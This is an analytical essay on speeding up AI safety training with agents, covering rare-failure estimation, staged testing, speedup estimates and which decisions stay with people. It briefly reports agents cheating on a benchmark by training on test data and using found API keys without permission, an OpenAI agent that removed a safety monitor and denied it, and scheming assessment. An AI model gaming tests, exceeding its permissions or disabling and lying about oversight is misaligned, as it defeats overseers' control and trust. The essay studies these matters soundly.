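MOSAIC's short search can establish large effects. Crescendo attacks succeeded 63% of the time against its final model, down from 91%, and about 30 attacks on each model are enough to detect a fall that large. Its two best rounds had safety scores of 4.46 and 4.67, but the search trained only one model on each mixture, so the gap is weak evidence that one mixture is better than the other. Dou and Yang also warn that some high-risk groups of prompts were too small to support detailed conclusions.

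### Estimating rare failures from fewer trials

Instead of waiting for a rare failure, a developer can sometimes make it more common and work back to its original rate. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 attempts, usually neither the original nor the fine-tuned model made the mistake even once. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to tell their failure rates apart by counting failures directly.

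Their method, ALE, needs about 1,000 labelled attempts, plus some unlabelled ones:

1. Work out how fine-tuning changed the probability of each next token, then push the model in the opposite direction, past the original, until the failure is common.
2. Use the unlabelled samples to find a strength of push at which the logarithm of the failure rate still changes in roughly a straight line.
3. Sample at that strength, count the failures, and use their token probabilities to calculate the slope of the line.
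4. Follow the line back to the original model and then to the fine-tuned one.

In one example, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts (12%) when pushed 4.5 steps past the original. Suppose the natural logarithm of the failure rate falls by 1.5 with each step back, a slope invented for illustration. The original model's failure rate would then be 0.12 × e^(−6.75), or about 1 in 7,000. The fine-tuned model, one step further back, would fail about once in 32,000 attempts.

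Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, but often not to compare two recipes whose rates differ by a factor of two. The method suits recipe developers, who have both versions of the model, but they must already know which failure to look for, have a way to label it, and be able to make it common by reversing the training.

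*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes an unsafe version of the model by editing its activations, samples from that version, and reweights the results to match the real model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) needs no access to the model's internals. Its method moves towards severe behaviour in stages and multiplies their probabilities, so three stages that each have a 1 in 10 chance imply a rate of 1 in 1,000.

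### From benchmarks to real use

Tests that come closer to real use generally take longer and allow fewer trials. The delays below are rough estimates because they depend on how many machines or people a developer can use.

| Test | One trial | Usual delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic benchmark | A prompt | Minutes | Familiar, fixed prompts |
| Behavioural audit | A conversation | Hours | Only scenarios the auditor invents |
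| Adaptive red-teaming | A whole attack campaign | Hours to days | Depends on the attacker's skill |
| Expert human testing | A whole campaign | Days to weeks | Very few trials |
| Long agent tasks | A task | Days | Few trials in simulated settings |
| Observation in use | A real message | Weeks | The harm has already happened |

**Automatic benchmarks** are fast enough to run on every recipe. Chen and colleagues' three ability tests take minutes on one GPU. They can also show large improvements clearly. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a benchmark stops being useful once models reach the top of its scale. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, it classed a test of online influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the test seemed saturated and partly because its targets were simulated people.

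**Behavioural audits** take more compute. In the GLM search, six scoring workers audited 340 checkpoints in a week, so each audit took at most about three hours of one worker's time. Anthropic's audits of its own models are larger. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. With about two sessions per scenario, the number of independent trials is between 1,150 and 2,300.

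In **adaptive red-teaming**, an attacker who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, as Kaur points out. One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts in a row without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A developer therefore has to test the attack on models already known to be acceptable or unsafe before treating its failure as strong evidence.

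**Expert human testing** is most informative when it breaks a model's safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse and found one jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. No benchmark score could outweigh that result. Expert testing is expensive, though. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, a 40-hour campaign costs $6,000, so testing 150 recipes would cost $900,000.

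**Long agent tasks** take a lot of machine time. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OSWorld measures capability, but if safety tasks took as long, the 3,000 trials without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, or 20 hours with 100 copies running at once. If each task took a day, the same 100 copies would need a month.

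**Observing a model in use** provides far more trials than any test, and a developer can get some of the same information before release by replaying old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the last response from real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write a replacement, and graded it. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

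OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse a browser tool as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 responses. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments, which testing on more conversations wouldn't fix.

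The method also can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers therefore still need people and automated attackers to search for such failures.

### Staged testing

Staged testing uses quick tests to screen many recipes and slow tests to check the few that remain. Suppose a search produces 150 recipes, and for each recipe a benchmark takes 0.1 hours, an audit 3 hours and a red-teaming campaign 40 hours. Running all three tests on every recipe would take about 6,500 hours. Running the benchmark on all 150, the audit on the best 20 and the campaign on the best three would take 195 hours.

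Using a benchmark to reduce further testing is worthwhile only if good recipes pass it. As a simplified example, suppose the benchmark picks 20 of 150 recipes and a perfect second test then finds the safest of the 20. The table shows how safe the final choice is on average, in standard deviations above a typical recipe.

| Correlation between benchmark score and true safety | Safety of the final choice |
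|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1.9 |
| −0.5 | 0.9 |

Giving the perfect test to all 150 recipes would also yield about 2.6. A mediocre benchmark therefore does little harm, as long as the shortlist is fairly long and the second test is good. Choosing the shortlist with a benchmark unrelated to safety is equivalent to drawing it at random. Using a benchmark that favours the wrong recipes is worse than a random draw, and no later test can recover a good recipe eliminated in the first stage.

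The correlation can turn negative when a test rewards a shortcut, such as the excessive refusal rewarded in the single-benchmark jailbreak searches. An over-refusal check therefore belongs in the first stage, to keep recipes that refuse too much from filling the shortlist.

A test can also lose its value when its prompts come from past failures. OpenAI's system cards report results on "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether changes in those results predicted which kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common after release. Among kinds whose rate changed by at least half, predictions from the challenging prompts got the direction right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Predictions from replayed conversations were right 92% of the time. The comparison covers a handful of releases from one company,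 and for GPT-5.4 the replayed conversations did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Still, it is a reason not to eliminate recipes based on old failures alone.

A developer can check the benchmark by also auditing a few randomly chosen recipes that it rejected. If five rejected recipes do as well in the audit as the shortlisted ones, the benchmark isn't helping, and the developer should lengthen the shortlist or change the benchmark. In the example above, this adds 15 hours to a 195-hour programme. It is also safer to use the benchmark only to remove clearly bad recipes, since Chen and colleagues' benchmark scores were a poor predictor of which of the better recipes would do best in an audit.

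## How much faster can safety training research become?

A team of agents can try 150 recipes in a weekend, but the slow tests that follow take as long as before. The speedup therefore depends on whether it is measured in recipes tried, researcher hours, or total time. Suppose a researcher tries two recipes a day for ten working days, and the best model then goes through 30 days of testing. With agents, the search covers 150 recipes in two days, and the researcher spends ten hours setting it up and reading the results, but the testing still takes 30 days.

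| | Researcher alone | With agents | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes tried per day | 2 | 75 | 38 times |
| Researcher time per recipe | 4 hours | 4 minutes | 60 times |
| Calendar time to a model the developer can trust | 40 days | 32 days | 1.25 times |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely in practice. Most published results measure recipes tried or researcher time, but calendar time determines whether safety training can keep up with new models.

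### Agents compared with 28 researchers

The best evidence on researcher time comes from Anthropic's work on automated researchers. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people for seven of the ten failures they studied. Each person had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method for the same benchmarks the agents used. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. The team then implemented each idea, trained the target model with three random seeds and scored the results as usual.

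On all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more of the headroom than the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to beat the human idea. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability gate and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. They averaged 8.6 hours on the other four, which implies an average of about 3.5 hours on those three.

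Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between researchers and agents, because the researchers couldn't improve their ideas after submitting them, while the agents read their scores and tried again. This matters a lot when one failed benchmark sets the total score to zero. Someone whose method slightly damaged instruction following might have fixed it in an hour by adding ordinary instruction data. The agents' final score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upwards. And the participants may not represent the strongest researchers, since people at leading laboratories may have more time, resources and incentive to develop a good idea.

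The costs are also hard to compare. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, but the $4 covers only the use of the language model, not the GPUs or the human work of building the system and checking the benchmarks. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 in model use. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) assumes $2.50 to $3 an hour for a rented H100 GPU, so five GPUs would add $600 to $720, and the H200s that the agents used may cost more. The total is about $1,600 for 150 tested methods, compared with up to $1,200 for one untested human idea. Agents are still far cheaper per idea, even if the exact ratio means little.

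Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents would benefit from human direction. They launched 30 new runs that each started from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. All the runs began with the same survey of published research, so the agents still relied on people's earlier ideas. But once the benchmarks exist, a researcher may not need to spend much time suggesting recipes.

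### Speeding up part of the work

If agents accelerate only part of a project, the rest limits the overall speedup. Let f be the share of the original time that the accelerated part takes, and k the factor by which it becomes faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − f and the accelerated part now takes f/k, so

$$\text{overall speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose one cycle of safety training takes ten days, four of them for design and coding. If agents do that part 20 times faster, it takes 0.2 days and the whole cycle takes 6.2, which is 1.6 times faster. The table varies the share of time spent on design and coding and how much agents speed up that part.

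| Share of the work accelerated | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20.0 |

Speeding up more of the work usually helps more than speeding up the same part further. If design and coding make up 40% of the work, making them instant would make the whole cycle only 1.7 times faster, while making 80% of the work five times faster would make it 2.8 times faster. In the ten-day example, design and coding take up only 3% of the new cycle, so a better coding agent would barely shorten it.

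### What parallel runs change

Developers can also shorten the training stage by running many recipes at once. Suppose the other six days of the cycle are three days of training and three of testing. With ten times as many GPUs, training takes 0.3 days and the cycle falls to 3.5 days, a speedup of 2.9. Testing takes three of those 3.5 days, so the speedup couldn't exceed 3.3 even if everything else were instant.

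Developers can test recipes in parallel only if the recipes are ready at the same time. A recipe that builds on the result of an earlier one has to wait for it. Choosing recipes without waiting for earlier results may make the outcome only slightly worse, because random search, which can run all its trials at once, came within two points of the Bayesian optimisers in Chwa and colleagues' comparison. Developers can also split some tests, such as a benchmark with thousands of separate prompts, across machines.

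Some delays remain however many GPUs a developer has. Testing recipes in parallel doesn't shorten any single training run. Red-teaming has to proceed in sequence because each message depends on the last reply, and more GPUs can't shorten a week of observing how people use a model. Parallel runs also don't reduce total compute, and trying more recipes makes it more likely that the best result was due to chance.

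### Capability work: ten hours and one GPU

Capability research is a useful comparison because its scores are usually easier to trust. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues gave agents a base model, a single H100 GPU and ten hours to improve the model's score on one benchmark. The agents had to find their own data and write the training code. The test covered four small base models and seven benchmarks, in areas including maths, coding, science and health advice.

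| Model | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5% |
| Base model shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official post-trained models | 51.1% |

The best agent tripled the base model's score, but much of that gain may have come from teaching it the expected answer format. Showing the base model some examples, with no training, raised its score to 18.1%. The agents did much better on narrow tasks. One trained Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's official version, which was built for general use.

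Results varied widely between runs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points. Some agents cheated by training on the test set, downloading a finished model or generating data without permission using API keys they found. Some also misjudged how long training would take. One agent's run on 203,000 examples timed out after more than five hours, and the agent then cut the data to 20,000. After a final run on 30,000 examples, its model scored 37.3% on a coding test, up from zero.

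Agents have been improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9% on *PostTrainBench*, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% about five months later. The paper's later conference version reports 27.9% for the best agent, and newer models would probably do better. The search method also matters. Liu and colleagues' structured search beat open-ended agents on tasks from the same benchmark.

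### Capability work: 38 hours per run

An experiment that Hugging Face described in August 2026 had much slower feedback. The team gave Claude Opus 5 a budget of 11,000 H100 hours to find the best data mixture for a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The agent could filter, reorder, repeat, import and generate data, but could not change the training or scoring code. Each run took about 38 hours on eight GPUs.

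The agent trained 19 models, and another seven runs failed. Its best mixture raised the average score over ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%, with gains on all ten. The human mixture it beat was a strong baseline, because five researchers had worked for months and used more than 200,000 H100 hours to develop the data pool and its mixture. But the agent started from that pool, so its smaller budget doesn't show that it could have done all of that work with much less compute.

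A faulty grader cost the agent three days. On one science benchmark, the grader accepted "B" and "B. Explanation", but rejected a correct "B" if a blank line came before the explanation. The agent tried to fix the low scores by changing the training data before it read the grading code and found the bug. For one mixture, the error reversed the result:

| Science benchmark | Baseline | New mixture |
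|---|---|---|
| Faulty grader | 69.2% | 64.6% |
| Corrected grader | 76.0% | 77.6% |

Once it had found the bug, the team could re-score every run without training any model again.

Hugging Face estimates that 1,000 such experiments would take about 304,000 H100 hours, or 13 months of continuous work on the four machines available to the agent. Fifty machines would cut that to about a month, but the team doubts that an agent could follow 50 lines of research at once without getting confused. The agent had already changed how it combined the benchmark scores several times, and the winner under its preferred score was different from the winner under the team's.

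Feedback can be far quicker for smaller jobs. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adapts small models to specific tasks, with training runs of 2 to 30 minutes. The agent improved on the base models by 1.6 to 83.8 points across eight benchmarks. In one search on science questions, the score rose from 5.3% to a best of 72.6% on the sixth of 11 iterations.

### Does safety gain less from automation?

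In these examples, the agents working on deception and jailbreaks trained each model in about 30 minutes, while the agent working on images waited 38 hours. This complicates the common claim that feedback in safety research is slower. Safety researchers can get a score quickly, but they need much longer to find out whether it measures what they intended.

Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because capability researchers get feedback more easily, while some safety failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

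frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, draws the line in terms of "number-go-up" tasks, which produce a score that anyone can check. Resistance to jailbreaks is one example. Whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models is much harder to score. The post argues that people should delegate the first kind of task to AI, which would free them to work on the second, and should build more safety benchmarks so that AI improves at safety research as well.

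A good reply to the pessimistic argument is that many known failures already have public benchmarks, and agents reduced all ten failures that Chen and colleagues tried. Capability researchers also rely on imperfect scores, as the faulty science grader shows. A developer who spends most of her time fixing familiar failures could therefore gain as much from agents as a capability team does.

But the reply covers only part of safety training. The science grader's mistake was easy to confirm because the correct answer was known. There are no known correct answers for how a model will behave in situations nobody has thought of. A good benchmark score can also overstate the improvement, as it did for the deception recipe. The more of a safety team's work goes into checking such scores and looking for new failures, the less the team gains from trying recipes faster.

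Faster capability research could make the problem worse even if safety research doesn't slow down. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and needs two months to test each one. If capability research becomes twice as fast, a new model is ready every three months, and testing takes up two thirds of that time instead of one third. If the speed doubles again, a new model is ready every six weeks, before the tests on the previous one are finished. The developer would then have to test two models at once, delay some models or test less.

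### Estimates from the laboratories

The most detailed estimate of research speedup at a laboratory comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

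The main evidence of acceleration is a capability index that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders will find this hard to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

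Other estimates from 2026 are mostly lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speedup factor of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and researcher Ryan Greenblatt's expectation of 1.15 to 1.3. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

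Individual researchers seem to feel a much larger effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of a speedup of about 12. She argues that this is compatible with a doubling of overall progress:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, since developers also use more training compute. To double the total rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
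2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute matter about equally, labour has to become faster by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace requires still more, perhaps ten times.

Staff reports are weak evidence by themselves. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of Anthropic's employee survey, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

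Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. He uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

In Tadepalli's model, ten times as much labour with the same compute gives only 3.5 times as much progress. A company whose researchers become faster therefore has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Once Tadepalli counts this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. If a safety team got better agents but no more GPUs, the model implies that its rate of progress would increase by a much smaller factor than its researchers' speed.

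All of these estimates concern capabilities. They show that a large speedup for individual researchers can shrink to a factor of about two for a whole laboratory, but they don't measure how much faster its safety research has become.

### A reasonable range

For routine recipe tuning, a speedup of **three to seven times** in calendar time seems plausible. Routine tuning here means fixing a known failure that already has good benchmarks, using training runs of an hour or less. The range assumes that design, coding and waiting for a person to look at the results take 70 to 90% of the original time, and that agents do this part 10 to 20 times faster. The formula then gives 2.7 to 6.9. The number of recipes tried per day could rise by much more.

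Longer training runs would reduce the gain. If a researcher needs eight hours to prepare a 38-hour run, instant preparation would make the cycle only 1.2 times faster. Parallel runs could still let the developer try more recipes in each cycle.

For safety training as a whole, a speedup of **1.2 to 2 times** is more realistic. This work includes finding new failures, building tests for them, expert red-teaming, long agent tasks and deciding whether the model is good enough. The range assumes that agents make 20 to 50% of the work 5 to 20 times faster, and that the developer keeps the same standard of testing. With these assumptions, the formula gives 1.2 to 1.9.

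There seems to be no published breakdown of how safety teams divide their time between these tasks, so the shares are rough guesses. The upper limit is the less certain one, because AI may speed up the testing too. If agents made half of the work 20 times faster and automated attackers and auditors halved the time for the rest, the overall speedup would be 3.6. The faster tests would have to be at least as good at finding failures as the ones they replace.

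## Which decisions still need people?

Before agents try any recipes, people have to define harmful behaviour, choose the tests and set the limits. After the search, they have to decide whether the winning model is good enough to release. Mistakes in these decisions matter more than a bad recipe does, because a search drops a bad recipe after one trial, while a bad definition of harm distorts the score of every recipe.

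### Defining harm

The rule-based reward that Mu and colleagues fitted depends on a content policy, which defines unsafe requests, and a behaviour policy, which sets out how the model should respond to each kind. The team assume that the people concerned have already debated and agreed on both, and don't address how to write good policies. Their experiments used a simplified content policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. That policy doesn't cover dangerous medical advice, so the reward has no rule against it, however well a program fits the weights.

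Real policies cover much more. In the October version of OpenAI's public policy, the *Model Spec* (2025), every rule has a level of authority. Nobody can override the root rules, which mostly forbid things like contributing to catastrophic risks or causing direct physical harm. If two root rules conflict, the model should by default do nothing. Many other rules are defaults that users or developers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example of each. A hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb, but a user who asks for a roast can override the default against abuse.

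OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new versions and found the most serious prohibitions unchanged, but points out that the five values often conflict.

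One of the changes shows how a policy decision can alter the result of a search. OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a folder and not to worry about side effects, and the agent deletes files that another program needs. A test based on the old rule might count this as a failure, while one based on the new rule might not. The recipe's safety score would then change even though the model had not. The effect may be small in practice, since users could already authorise a lot.

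Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the company's final authority on how Claude should behave. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the constitution is a crucial part of training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Character is probably harder to score than compliance with rules, because people can disagree about whether a response was wise, while it is fairly easy to check whether a response contains instructions for a weapon. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a search for a specialised model may need a different policy.

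OpenAI makes the final decisions about its Model Spec, and Anthropic does the same for its constitution. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and a group from many departments approves the final text. The company also asks the public for feedback. One of the three goals in the 2025 version is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, so the policy serves the company's interests as well as its users' safety. Many people inside and outside Anthropic contributed to the constitution, as did several Claude models.

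### Labelling and checking the tests

A policy needs graders before a search can use it. Mu and colleagues read 518 model-written responses and labelled whether each statement in their rules was true of each response. The right behaviour was to comply in 268 cases, refuse briefly in 132 and refuse sympathetically in 118. They then adjusted the graders' instructions by hand to match their labels.

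The team measured the best grader's 94% accuracy on the same 518 responses, so the grader may do slightly worse on new ones. The figure measures agreement with one team's reading of the policy. If that team had labelled every refusal that gives a reason as "judgemental", a grader that scored well would have repeated the mistake, and any search that used it would have favoured curt refusals.

Chen and colleagues used mostly existing benchmarks, which they checked by hand. For each one, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses. The longer version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, lists four conditions for accepting a benchmark:

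- The correct answers really are correct.
- The benchmark differs from the others for the same failure, for example in its subject or its scoring.
- The responses show the behaviour in question, not a model that has misunderstood the test.
- The benchmark runs in about 30 minutes, if necessary on a smaller sample.

Reading 25 items is enough to find a common fault but not a rare one:

| Share of items with a fault | Chance that 25 items include at least one |
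|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | over 99% |

Hugging Face's agent lost three days to a faulty science grader that lowered one model's score by 13 points. If the grader misgraded 13% of the responses, a person reading 25 of them next to their grades would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If a benchmark had wrong answers for 5% of its items, the same check would find no errors more than a quarter of the time. Errors at that rate are tolerable early in a search but could determine which of two good recipes ranks higher.

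The checks take a modest amount of work. Ten failures with three to five benchmarks each make 30 to 50 benchmarks. At 50 items per benchmark, that is 1,500 to 2,500 items to read. One person spending two minutes per item would need roughly one to two weeks. Some of the work recurs, because a benchmark that suits one model may be too easy for the next.

Designing the held-out test requires subtler judgement. Chen and colleagues wanted it to involve new situations but the same underlying mechanism as the scored benchmarks. They treat lying under pressure and obeying an instruction to lie as different mechanisms, although both are deception. If a developer defines the mechanism too narrowly, the held-out test will resemble the scored benchmarks, and a recipe that generalises poorly will pass. A good recipe may fail if she defines it too broadly, because the test would include problems the recipe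 wasn't meant to fix.

Some tests also contain a policy decision that is easy to overlook. In the jailbreak audit, a clear refusal gets the best score, 1, while a response that mostly refuses but gives some hedged help gets 2 to 4. A developer whose policy is to give a broad, safe overview rather than a flat refusal would need a different scale. Otherwise, the search would push the model away from that policy.

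### Setting the limits

Suppose a search ends with two recipes, and the developer wants the one with the lowest attack success rate among those within the over-refusal limit.

| Recipe | Attack success | Over-refusal | Within a 5% limit? | Within a 6% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 12% | 4.5% | Yes | Yes |
| F | 6% | 5.5% | No | Yes |

With a 5% limit she releases E, and with a 6% limit she releases F, which has half the attack success rate of E.

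To see what she is choosing between, suppose the model receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 attacks a day. Let w be the number of needless refusals that she considers as bad as one harmful answer. The daily cost of each recipe, counted in needless refusals, is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{E:}&\quad 45{,}000+120w\\
\text{F:}&\quad 55{,}000+60w
\end{aligned}
$$

F prevents 60 more harmful answers than E but causes 10,000 more refusals, so it is better if w, the number of refusals considered as bad as one harmful answer, is above about 167. Someone who sets w at 50 should choose E, and someone who sets it at 500 should choose F.

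Experiments can supply almost every number in this calculation, including both error rates, the number of attacks and perhaps how often a harmful answer leads to an injury. But they can't measure w, because it expresses how much one person's safety should count against the inconvenience of many others. Two developers could therefore agree on all the data and still choose different recipes. OpenAI similarly explains that it writes a Spec because no level of intelligence settles how a model should balance conflicting values.

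A survey could provide useful evidence of what value of w the public would choose, but somebody would still have to decide whom to ask, how to combine their answers and whether the majority's preference should determine the value. People who rarely need help with sensitive subjects might accept refusals that mostly affect nurses or security researchers.

Published searches vary widely in their limits on refusing harmless requests. ReSI rejects a recipe if the share of harmless requests answered drops by more than three points, while the gate in Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark jailbreak searches accepted models that refused up to 42% of harmless requests. The prompts differed, so the limits aren't directly comparable, but they suggest there is no common standard.

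A limit also needs a test precise enough to enforce it. Reliably distinguishing E's over-refusal rate from F's would take about 7,400 harmless prompts per model. XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so F would pass a 5% limit on it by chance more than a third of the time.

### Noticing new failures

A search can't reduce a failure that has no test. Some failures have no test because they first appear in new models. Chen and colleagues also point to failures that seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a test. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Testing a model with a list of harmful requests wouldn't reveal this behaviour, because nobody asked for it. Somebody has to notice such an incident, decide whether it reflects a general tendency and write a test for it.

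OpenAI finds gaps between the Spec and its models' behavior through public feedback and patterns that staff see in development. It expects gaps to keep appearing, partly because real use includes situations that no training process covers. A model can also give the right responses in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

Models could do some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* proposes training a model to forecast failures. It would learn by predicting the failures of each past generation of models from what developers knew about the previous one. The paper also proposes a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a full test. This tool seems closer to practical use, since A3 already expands one example of bad behaviour into many test queries. The forecaster would have only a few generations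 to learn from, and only the failures that people noticed in them.

### Deciding when to release

Stopping a search is easy to automate, for example by ending it after 48 hours or when scores level off. Deciding whether to release the model is harder, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls this judgement an overall safety assessment and focuses on the probability that a model is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

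The main difficulty is that the evidence overlaps. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is scheming, then runs ten studies that all come out clean. Each study is twice as likely to come out clean if the model isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds in the model's favour are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and the last nine add nothing to the first, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance is 33%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but the results don't show where.

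Recipe searches have this problem too. When Claude models propose the recipes, check the code and grade the audits, three reassuring results may provide little more evidence than one.

For many failures, developers can correct a wrong decision to release a model. If it flatters people or refuses too much, users complain and the developer retrains it. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with failures that can't be handled this way. Physicists could drop the idea of an aether, a supposed medium for light, after experiments counted against it, but a developer can't safely release a possibly dangerous model to find out whether the safety assessment was wrong.

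### Do people need to supply the methods?

The evidence that people need to suggest recipes is much weaker, since Chen and colleagues' agents did about as well without a researcher's starting idea as with one.

The instructions may explain part of this result. The agent first had to implement the researcher's idea faithfully, but it could then change the idea, add others or switch to something better. A guided run could therefore end up using little of the original idea. Since all the runs also drew on the same published research, Chen and colleagues say the experiment tests whether a person needs to set the direction, not whether human ideas help.

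In at least one case, deception, the researcher and the agents had nearly the same idea. Both of their best methods trained the model to stick to its own honest answer under pressure. The agents' version added matched pairs of true and false claims. The researcher's version concentrated on prompts where the model had given in, and moved the weights partway back to their original values if the model lost ability. A judge model also rated the human ideas as no more novel than the agents' winning methods. On a scale from 1 to 100, the human ideas scored 36 for novelty on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' methods.

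People made most of the important decisions before these runs began. They chose the failures to address, the target models and the benchmarks, and they banned training on a stronger model's responses. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The experiment supports leaving the search for methods to agents, at least when training takes 30 minutes and good benchmarks exist. It doesn't show that human refinement would improve the results.

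### Could models take over the other decisions?

Models already help with several of these tasks, and there is a good argument for giving them more. People are slow, so someone checking a benchmark might read 25 items, while a model could read all 200 in minutes. People also aren't especially reliable. Some of Mu and colleagues' annotators, for example, favoured responses that referred users to a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help anyone outside the country.

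Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could go wrong even if no agent is trying to cause harm. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a test result implies about real behaviour. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the agents learn to produce what people approve, and the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers are worst at catching.

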